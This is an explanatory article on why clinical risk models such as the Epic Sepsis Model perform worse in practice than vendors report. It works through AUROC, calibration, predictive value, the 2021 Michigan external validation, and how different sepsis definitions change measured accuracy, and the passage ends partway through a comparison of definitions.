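# Why clinical risk models perform worse in practice than their vendors claim: the Epic Sepsis Model and other cases

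## What is a clinical risk model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a medical outcome, either a condition the patient already has or one that may develop in the next hours or weeks. Nurses can calculate some risk scores on paper, but many hospitals now run the models inside the electronic health record, the software that holds each patient's measurements, test results, prescriptions and notes. A program can then recalculate every patient's risk as new data arrive, at almost no extra cost.

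Epic Systems, an American company, sells one of the most widely used record systems, along with ready-made models that predict sepsis, sudden deterioration on the ward, readmission within 30 days and death in intensive care. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to others, either as they are or adjusted to local data. A model that does well at the original hospitals may do poorly elsewhere. Judging how well it does depends on which measure is used, and people easily confuse the measures.

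In the best-known case, the model predicts sepsis, which occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a federal figure that about one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality. But sepsis is hard to tell from milder illness in its early hours, and experts disagree on how to define it.

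### From vital signs to an alert

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency-department model with only five inputs: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count and mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat). Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives with a cough and a temperature of 38.4 °C, and a nurse enters her vital signs in the record. An hour later, the laboratory reports a high white cell count. By then her pulse has risen to 115 and her blood pressure has fallen.

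What the software does with those numbers depends on the kind of model. In a logistic regression, the type Epic used for the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, the program multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With invented weights, the woman's first readings might give z = −4.0, a risk of 1.8%, and her later ones z = −2.5, a risk of 7.6%. The 2016 model had an alert threshold of 5%, so only the later readings would alert a clinician. Someone would then have to examine her and decide whether to order cultures, fluids, antibiotics or nothing.

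Epic's first version uses more data than this, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among its inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that both versions score patients in the emergency department and on the wards from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A patient who stays three days therefore receives nearly 300 scores, any one of which can set off an alert.

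Choosing the threshold is more a medical decision than a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each patient who needed one, while acting at 5% means accepting up to nineteen. Nineteen may be acceptable when the intervention is a quick bedside check, but perhaps not when it is a course of strong antibiotics.

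### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Vendors and researchers most often report a model's accuracy as its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" (some papers call it the c-statistic). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient later found to have the outcome, such as sepsis, than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

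The AUROC for a few patients can be worked out by hand. Suppose two patients with sepsis scored 30 and 12, and three without it scored 20, 8 and 5. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient who scored 30 scored higher than all three patients without sepsis, and the patient who scored 12 scored higher than two of them. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

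In 2021 a University of Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the first Epic Sepsis Model, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the new figure was soon misinterpreted. The university's press release described the model as "correctly sorting patients on their risk of sepsis just 63% of the time". That is defensible if readers know that the sorting is of pairs of patients, but most will take it to mean that the model is right about 63% of patients. Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Commonly used sepsis model fails to identify over two-thirds of patients* reported that the model identified 63% of sepsis cases, even though it had just reported that the model missed 67% of them and so caught only about a third.

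An AUROC of 0.63 means that if patients who develop sepsis are randomly paired with patients who don't, the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis in about 63 of every 100 pairs. Guessing would get about 50. AUROC doesn't measure the share of sepsis cases the model catches or the share of patients it classifies correctly. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, a program that never raised an alert would classify about 93% of patients correctly but catch no cases. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives every patient the same score.

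The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have or develop the condition. Researchers usually check calibration by plotting predicted risk against observed risk. Predictions can be too high or too low overall, or they can be too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated.

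Poor calibration can cause harm even when a model ranks patients well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

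### How many alerts are right

Clinical staff encounter a model mostly through its alerts, which three further measures describe. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Both group patients by outcome, which nobody knows yet when an alert appears. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient has sepsis or will get it. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome.

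PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. For example, two hospitals might each run the same model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 1,000 patients.

| | Outcome in 10% of patients | Outcome in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 80 of 170 = 47% | 16 of 114 = 14% |

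The model is the same in both columns. The second hospital has fewer cases to find and slightly more patients to flag by mistake, so its staff must check about seven patients for each true case, where staff at the first check about two. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients with the outcome:

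PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as is conventional, though *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that both can shift somewhat with prevalence in practice.

A rate of 2% is realistic. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put sudden deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 events per patient per day, and Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 2.2% to 7.1% of hospital visits across four American health systems. At lower rates, even a model that ranks patients very well raises mostly false alarms. The five-input model of 2016 had an AUROC of 0.953, and at its 5% threshold it reached 76% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its PPV was 5.8%, so roughly sixteen of every seventeen alerts were false. These figures imply that severe sepsis occurred in about 4 in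 1,000 visits, and this low rate is the main reason its PPV was so low. Triage nurses in the same study had a slightly higher PPV, 6.1%, but caught fewer of the cases.

The 5.8% figure also suggests that the model's risk estimates were too high. Every patient it flagged had an estimated risk of at least 5%, and some presumably had a much higher one, so if those estimates had been accurate, well over 5% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis.

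Romero-Brufau and colleagues think AUROC can mislead hospitals, and they illustrate this with two sample scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93, but at a sensitivity of 85% it produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which about one in nine is correct. The other has an AUROC of 0.88, but at a sensitivity of 70% it produces six alerts a day, of which about one in three is correct. A ward might prefer the second. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that AUROC misleads when outcomes are rare, because it measures ranking and was not designed to account for the consequences of errors. But they also say that no AUROC is high enough to label a model useful, so the disagreement matters little to anyone deciding whether to switch a model on.

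They recommend a measure such as net benefit for that decision. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive given a weight that depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel one true one. The first hospital in the table therefore has a net benefit of 80 − 90/9 = 70 true positives per 1,000 patients, and the second has 16 − 98/9, or about 5.

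### Testing a model in a new setting

All these measures require patients with known outcomes, and the results depend on where those patients come from. A developer who tests a model on the patients used to build it will overestimate its accuracy, because the model's weights have partly adapted to chance patterns in those patients' data, a problem called overfitting. The standard precaution is internal validation, in which the developer fits the model on some of the patients and tests it on the rest, either once or many times with different splits.

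Internal validation exposes overfitting, but the held-out patients still come from the same hospitals as the patients used to build the model, with the same laboratory machines and the same habits of ordering tests and recording diagnoses. Because both groups come from a single pool, the average predicted risk will match the overall rate of the outcome, as Van Calster and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Internal validation therefore cannot show that a model would overestimate everyone's risk elsewhere, which is a common fault.

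Testing on later patients at the same hospitals (temporal validation) is somewhat harder, because treatments and the mix of patients may have changed in the meantime. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) still ranks it as a weak design. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Temporal validation meets this definition, so a model can be called externally validated without having been tested at other hospitals. Testing at other hospitals is more demanding, and a vendor that sells to hundreds of them needs to do it.

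A model's accuracy can be much lower in external data than in the data used to develop it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in development data and 0.64 in external data. They also warn that a good result at one new hospital applies only to that hospital in that period and does not guarantee a good result at another.

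A model can fail in a new setting in three ways, and a single headline figure usually reveals only one of them. The first is that it may rank patients badly, so that those who develop sepsis score about the same as those who do not. The AUROC measures this. Rescaling the risks cannot fix poor ranking because it leaves the patients in the same order, so the model needs new weights or better inputs.

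A model may instead rank patients well but give wrong probabilities, as NICE Framingham did. Van Calster and colleagues find that calibration typically suffers more than ranking when a model is used in a different place or period. Poor calibration is also easier to fix, since a hospital with data on enough past patients can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking.

A model's alerts may be useless even when its ranking and probabilities are acceptable. The outcome may be so rare that staff spend their time on false alarms, or the warning may come after a doctor has already acted. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more patients. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the total fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low.

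## What did the 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model find?

In June 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The model ranked patients by sepsis risk only modestly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis but flagged 18% of all hospitalizations. Epic disputed the team's methods, while one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong.

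### The model and Epic's own figures

Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure penalizes large weights, so an input gets one only if the data clearly support it. This reduces overfitting to the patients in the sample, but it can't correct for hospitals missing from the sample.

The Epic Sepsis Model was built on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Michigan Medicine was not one of the three, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The Michigan study was therefore an external validation, since it tested the model at a different health system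 and in a later period.

Epic claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* traces these numbers to Epic's internal documents and to results that Epic had presented with researchers from other health systems. Patel and colleagues report that Epic gave no single estimate, and they treat the two numbers as the ends of a 95% confidence interval from studies at three sites. The difference matters to a buyer because a range of results across sites would show how much the model's accuracy varies between hospitals, whereas a confidence interval shows only how far chance might have moved an estimate. The 2021 study's AUROC of 0.63 is well below Epic's numbers under either interpretation.

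By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers using the model, representing hundreds of hospitals. Michigan Medicine also had a licence. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning there. According to Healthcare Innovation, which cites a report in *Wired*, this work made him curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed.

### How the Michigan team tested it

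The team used stored records of 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. It counted a patient as having sepsis if they met either of two definitions. One was the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) explains that the team combined the definitions because hospitals mostly track sepsis for surveillance and to measure quality of care. By the combined definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

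The team used the highest score from each hospital stay, but for patients with sepsis it ignored every score after sepsis began. Suppose a patient's highest score is 4 before they meet the sepsis criteria at 2 p.m., and their score reaches 15 at 5 p.m., after doctors have started antibiotics. The team would record this patient's score as 4 and count the case as missed.

This choice greatly affects the measured accuracy. Kamran and colleagues later analysed 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, from October 2018 to December 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score until discharge, but 0.62, almost the same as the 2021 result, when they stopped counting once patients met the sepsis criteria. Scores that rise after sepsis has set in improve the first figure but provide no advance warning.

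The University of Michigan press release describes the 2021 rule slightly differently, as removing scores that came after a clinician had intervened. That would be a stricter test, because clinicians often start treatment before a patient formally meets the criteria. Kamran and colleagues ran the stricter test separately, and the model did even worse.

### What the alerts caught and missed

The AUROC of 0.63 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain why it was lower than the range Epic reported.

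The team also measured how well each score separated patients who would develop sepsis within the next 4, 8, 12 or 24 hours from those who would not. The AUROC was higher by this measure, rising from 0.72 for the 24-hour horizon to 0.76 for the 4-hour one. But a single patient contributes many scores to this calculation, and few of them come just before sepsis begins. Clinicians who rechecked patients every time the score passed 6 would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

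The model was also poorly calibrated. Epic has described the score as indicating "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", which does not make clear whether a score of 6 should mean a 6% risk. For alerts, the model's poor ranking of patients by risk was the more serious fault, because correcting the probabilities would not have improved the ranking.

Michigan Medicine used an alert threshold of 6. Readers can rebuild the full table of counts from the study's published figures by using subtraction to fill in the remaining cells.

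| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It correctly left 29,775 of the 35,903 hospitalizations without sepsis unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Of the 6,971 hospitalizations it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. Staff would have checked about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it or would get it.

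The model predicted sepsis better than chance. It flagged 18% of hospitalizations and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, whereas flagging the same number at random would have caught about 460. Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with a hospital average of just under 7%.

The study also reported a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of the patients who were not flagged did not develop sepsis. In the hospital as a whole, 93% of patients did not develop sepsis. The absence of an alert therefore lowered a patient's risk from just under 7% to just over 5%, which is hardly enough for a nurse to stop watching for sepsis.

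Published accounts give different figures for how many patients staff would need to evaluate to find one case if each patient triggered only one alert. Singh's figure in the university's press release is 8, while Healthcare Innovation gives 15. The counts support Singh's figure, because 6,971 divided by 843 is 8.3. Fifteen is the number staff would need to evaluate without the model, since 38,455 divided by 2,552 is 15.1.

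### The 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly

A sepsis alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted. To estimate how often that was the case, the team checked whether patients had received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not. These 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis.

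The 7% is a share of all patients with sepsis, including the many whom clinicians treated on time. Jercich writes that the model caught "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", and Fierce Healthcare quotes similar wording from the study itself. This wording is easy to misread as meaning that the model found 7 of every 100 patients whom clinicians had missed.

Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. This gives a better estimate, with the approximate counts below.

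| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 685 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 865 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis on time. The model flagged 183 of the roughly 865 others, or about 21%. That is three times the 7% in the headlines, but the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom clinicians did treat on time, so it was roughly half as likely to flag the patients who most needed an alert. One possible reason is that some patients show few of the usual signs of sepsis, which makes it hard for both doctors and software to detect. Another is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its scores could rise because a doctor had already acted.

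The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, or 38 for each of these 183 patients. Over the ten and a half months of the study, that comes to about 22 newly flagged patients a day, including about four a week who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics on time.

It is unclear whether prompt alerts would have helped those four. The team ignored scores from after the onset of sepsis, so each of the 183 had crossed the threshold before sepsis began. Staff who acted on the alert might therefore have started antibiotics sooner. But the team used each patient's highest score from any time in the stay before onset. A patient who crossed the threshold on Monday and developed sepsis on Thursday would count as a success, even if a nurse had checked the patient on Monday and found nothing wrong.

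### Epic's reply

Epic responded to the study in statements to several trade publications. It objected to the threshold, said the team had left out a necessary tuning step, pointed to the 183 patients as a benefit, and rejected the charge of secrecy.

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had picked a low threshold that would suit "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net". Such a team goes to the bedside of patients who may be deteriorating and can check many of them. Epic said that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

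The objection is partly right about the 12% PPV and the 18% alert rate, which would probably both look better at a higher threshold. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would be 0.63 whether the hospital set its alerts at 6, 8 or 30. The worst result was that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6. A higher threshold would have missed at least as many, because a patient whose score never reached 6 would never have reached 8 either.

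Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan Medicine's operations committee chose the threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also used 6, on Epic's recommendation.

Epic's second point was that a hospital must tune the model before real use, but its public statements did not specify any tuning that would have raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.76. Choosing a threshold and deciding who receives the alerts cannot change how the model ranks patients. Refitting the weights to the hospital's own records could improve the ranking, but Epic introduced that option only with version 2, in 2022. Restricting the model to certain wards would change the mix of patients, which might raise or lower the AUROC.

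Epic's best argument for the model is based on the 183 patients. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, a company spokesperson conceded that clinicians recognize many septic patients on their own and said that the model is meant to find the harder cases. By that standard, the model's overall sensitivity of 33% matters less, because most of the patients it missed were already getting antibiotics. A hospital might reasonably decide that finding four more patients a week is worth 150 alerts.

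But the model does poorly by the same standard, since it flagged only about a fifth of the patients whom clinicians had been slow to treat. The spokesperson also said that the model had identified patients "up to 4 hours earlier" than clinicians did, but that maximum doesn't show the usual lead time. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. That result concerns what happened to patients after a hospital adopted the system, and it doesn't show how well the model separates patients with sepsis from the rest.

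The Michigan team complained in its paper of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs, and that its customer website has accuracy figures and information on training. Both accounts can be true, since customers could read the documents but outside researchers and patients could not, and no journal had reviewed them. Even with the full formula, a hospital can't tell how often the alerts will be right without comparing the scores with what happened to its own patients.

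### A dispute about what counts as sepsis

Singh was more generous to Epic than most of the coverage. In the university's press release, he said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis and that the two sides "differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's account, Epic's model learned to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". On Twitter, he asked people not to "dunk" on the company and praised it for letting other developers run their own models inside its record system. But he argued that a company that controls the marketplace and sells its own models there deserves closer scrutiny.

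On this account, Epic's AUROC measures how well the model predicts a clinician's decision to treat and a hospital's decision to bill, while the Michigan AUROC measures how well it predicts whether patients meet a set of clinical criteria. Hospitals bought the model to find sepsis that their staff had not yet noticed. The Michigan figure is much closer to measuring that, so Epic's figure was a poor guide for buyers even if it was accurate.

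The comparison with Epic's results can't support the press release's stronger claim that the team's changes to the definition and timing brought the AUROC down from Epic's range to 0.63. Epic's patients came from three other health systems and an earlier period, so some of the gap may reflect different patients and habits of care. In a 2026 study that shares two authors with the 2021 one (Singh and Andrew Wong), Wong and colleagues list three likely contributors: the outcome label, the use of antibiotics as an input, and the model's limited ability to work at new hospitals. They don't say how much each contributed.

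### How far one hospital's result applies elsewhere

Michigan Medicine is a single academic centre, and such centres tend to receive the sickest and most complicated patients, which probably lowered the model's measured performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A community hospital with simpler cases might have measured a higher AUROC.

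Other hospitals got better results. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), which predates the Michigan study, reported an AUROC of 0.73 for version 1 at UCHealth in Colorado. With a threshold of 5, the model caught 66% of sepsis cases, and 44% of its flags were correct. Sepsis occurred in 18% of the hospitalizations in that study, well over twice the Michigan rate, which by itself would considerably raise the share of correct flags. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems, including Michigan's, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

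Michigan's result is near the bottom of the known range, but it was not due to chance alone. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies with a combined 922,754 patients or visits and found an AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). They also found that almost all of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a weak guide to how well the model will perform at any particular hospital.

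In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published alongside the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued that a model that succeeds in one place or period may fail in another, and that hospitals need external validation of proprietary models before adopting them widely. They compared this work to adapting national treatment guidelines to local patients, which health systems already pay clinicians to do. They urged health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate models in the same way.

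The argument applies to bad results as well as good ones. A hospital that switched the model off because of Michigan's AUC of 0.63 would be relying on results from other hospitals' patients, as was a hospital that switched it on because of the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

Hospitals can test a model without understanding its formula if they have its scores and the patients' outcomes. Habib and colleagues had worried that models more complex than logistic regression might present "insurmountable barriers to local external validation", in which case developers would have to publish more about their models or share code and data on request. Wong and colleagues were nevertheless able to test the more complex version 2 at four health systems, in much the same way as the Michigan team had tested version 1. Testing also takes money and staff, since someone has to collect the scores, define the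 outcome and do the analysis. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1.

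## How does the definition of sepsis change a model's measured accuracy?

Singh attributed the disagreement with Epic to the definition of sepsis, and no laboratory test could have settled it. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) describes sepsis as a syndrome with no gold-standard diagnostic test. Cultures of a patient's blood or urine cannot serve as that test because they are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases.

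A doctor at the bedside therefore judges from signs of infection and failing organs. Researchers with tens of thousands of stored records can't do that for every patient, so they write a rule that a program can apply. The rule produces the outcome label, which records whether each patient had sepsis and when it began. Both parts affect a model's measured accuracy, because researchers use the first to check whether an alert was right and the second to check whether it came early enough to count.

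According to CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance*, different purposes need different definitions. A rule for counting cases nationally should work the same way in every hospital, but its results can arrive weeks late with little harm. Researchers use such rules to evaluate models that are meant to give results within hours.

### How four common rules work

The simplest definition uses billing codes. After a patient leaves, a coder reads the doctors' notes and assigns diagnosis codes for the bill, and any patient with a sepsis code counts as a case. The codes don't give a time of day, so the time of onset needs another source. Epic used the clinician's first intervention. *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction* used the first hour in which the chart showed both inflammation and organ dysfunction. Coding habits and payments also affect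 which patients get a sepsis code. The CDC toolkit notes that sepsis coding rose steadily over a decade while coding for the most common underlying infections stayed level or fell. It suggests greater awareness and higher payments for sepsis as likely causes.

Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection if staff took a culture and then gave an antibiotic within 72 hours, or gave the antibiotic first and took the culture within 24 hours. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The patient has sepsis if this score rises by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. If the patient has no known earlier organ problems, the starting score is assumed to be zero.

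Researchers who say they use Sepsis-3 still disagree about when sepsis begins. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, date onset from the first culture or antibiotic, as does *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* uses the first hour in which the SOFA score has risen by two, and *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* uses the suspicion of infection or the organ failure, whichever came first. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) had no culture data from its Berlin hospital, so it inferred infection from three days of antibiotics. A 2024 paper on such differences states its finding in its title, *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*.

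SEP-1 is a measure that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses to check whether hospitals treat severe sepsis promptly. Under the terms in NQF's *Measure Worksheet*, a document of the National Quality Forum, it covers only inpatients with a sepsis diagnosis code. Hospital staff called abstractors then read the chart. As CHA's *Identifying Time Zero* (2019) explains, severe sepsis begins when a clinician documents it or when the chart meets three criteria within six hours of each other:

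- a note of an infection;
- at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as a temperature above 38.3 °C or a pulse above 90;
- one sign of organ dysfunction, such as a lactate above 2 mmol/L (lactate is an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues are under stress).

The onset is the time of the last of the three, so SEP-1 tends to date sepsis late.

Whether a patient counts as having sepsis can depend on the wording of a clinician's note. Under the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Data Dictionary for Severe Sepsis or Septic Shock* (2019), which follows the federal rules, "possible" pneumonia is an infection and "questionable" pneumonia is not. A positive culture doesn't count unless a clinician has written that the patient has an infection. Even trained reviewers struggle to judge cases consistently. *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance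 rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that three abstractors who reviewed the same 80 cases agreed on the time of onset in only 29. The study allowed a difference of only one minute, which is strict, but the abstractors also disagreed about how many patients had received the required care. One found that 9 of the 80 had, and another found that 19 had.

The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count sepsis cases from electronic records. *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis* describes its two parts. The first is a blood culture with at least four consecutive days of new antibiotics, or fewer if the patient dies or moves to another hospital. The second is organ dysfunction, such as a lactate of 2 mmol/L or more, or the start of mechanical ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure. Dutta and colleagues date the onset to the earliest of the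 culture, the antibiotics and the organ dysfunction.

### One patient under all four rules

Suppose a 66-year-old man arrives at a hospital at 8:00 with a temperature of 38.6 °C and a pulse of 104. Blood results at 9:00 show a slightly low platelet count and slightly reduced kidney function, each worth one SOFA point. A doctor takes blood cultures at 10:00, writes "possible pneumonia" at 10:30 and starts antibiotics at 10:45. At 13:30 the laboratory reports a lactate of 2.4. The man recovers quickly, and the doctor stops the antibiotics after three days. The discharge summary mentions sepsis, so the coder adds a sepsis code.

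The hospital's model raised its first alert at 11:30. A researcher who ignores all scores after onset would reach these verdicts:

| Rule | Sepsis? | Onset | The 11:30 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code, onset at clinician's action | Yes | 10:00 | Too late, so a missed case |
| Sepsis-3, onset at first culture or antibiotic | Yes | 10:00 | Too late, so a missed case |
| SEP-1 | Yes | 13:30 | Correct, two hours early |
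| Adult Sepsis Event | No | None | False alarm |

With a fourth day of antibiotics, he would also have counted as a case under the Adult Sepsis Event, with an onset at 10:00 on the first day. The decision to continue antibiotics, made three days later, would have changed the model's result under that definition from a false alarm to a missed case. If the discharge summary had said only "pneumonia", he would have had no sepsis code, so the alert would have been a false alarm under the billing rule and the hospital would not have reviewed his chart for SEP-1.

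### The label behind version 1

Epic built version 1 on the billing rule, and the Michigan team tested it on patients who met either the CDC definition or a rule resembling SEP-1. The labels overlap because the second Michigan rule also required a diagnosis code, but they differ for patients whom doctors treated for sepsis and who had no sepsis diagnosis on their bills. The Michigan team counted many of these patients as cases, while Epic's training data included such patients as examples without sepsis, so fitting the model would have reduced the weights on whatever signs they showed.

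Such patients are probably common. The CDC toolkit reports that when researchers checked both methods against medical records, the surveillance definition found more of the true cases than billing codes did, with similar specificity. Singh said in the University of Michigan press release that billing also differs between hospitals and between services. A model fitted to billing codes from three health systems picks up their coding habits along with the signs of sepsis, and a fourth system may code differently.

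The definition of sepsis also sets the time of onset, and so whether an alert counts as early. Suppose a patient meets the clinical criteria at noon, the model's score rises at 14:00, and treatment starts at 18:00. The score rose two hours after onset by the clinical criteria, but four hours before onset by Epic's label, which dates onset from treatment. Slow treatment therefore makes a model look better under a label like Epic's.

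For this patient, Epic's timing is arguably fairer, because an alert at 14:00 could have brought her treatment forward by four hours. But Epic's label includes her only if someone eventually recognized her sepsis and the hospital billed for it.

### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues changed only the definition of sepsis, whereas at Michigan the patients, hospitals and years had changed too. They studied nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system that had trained version 2 of Epic's model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, using a Sepsis-3 label. Between March and August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, without showing the scores to staff. The researchers tested the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, against three definitions of sepsis. For SEP-1, they used a version that a program can compute without abstractors.

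| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

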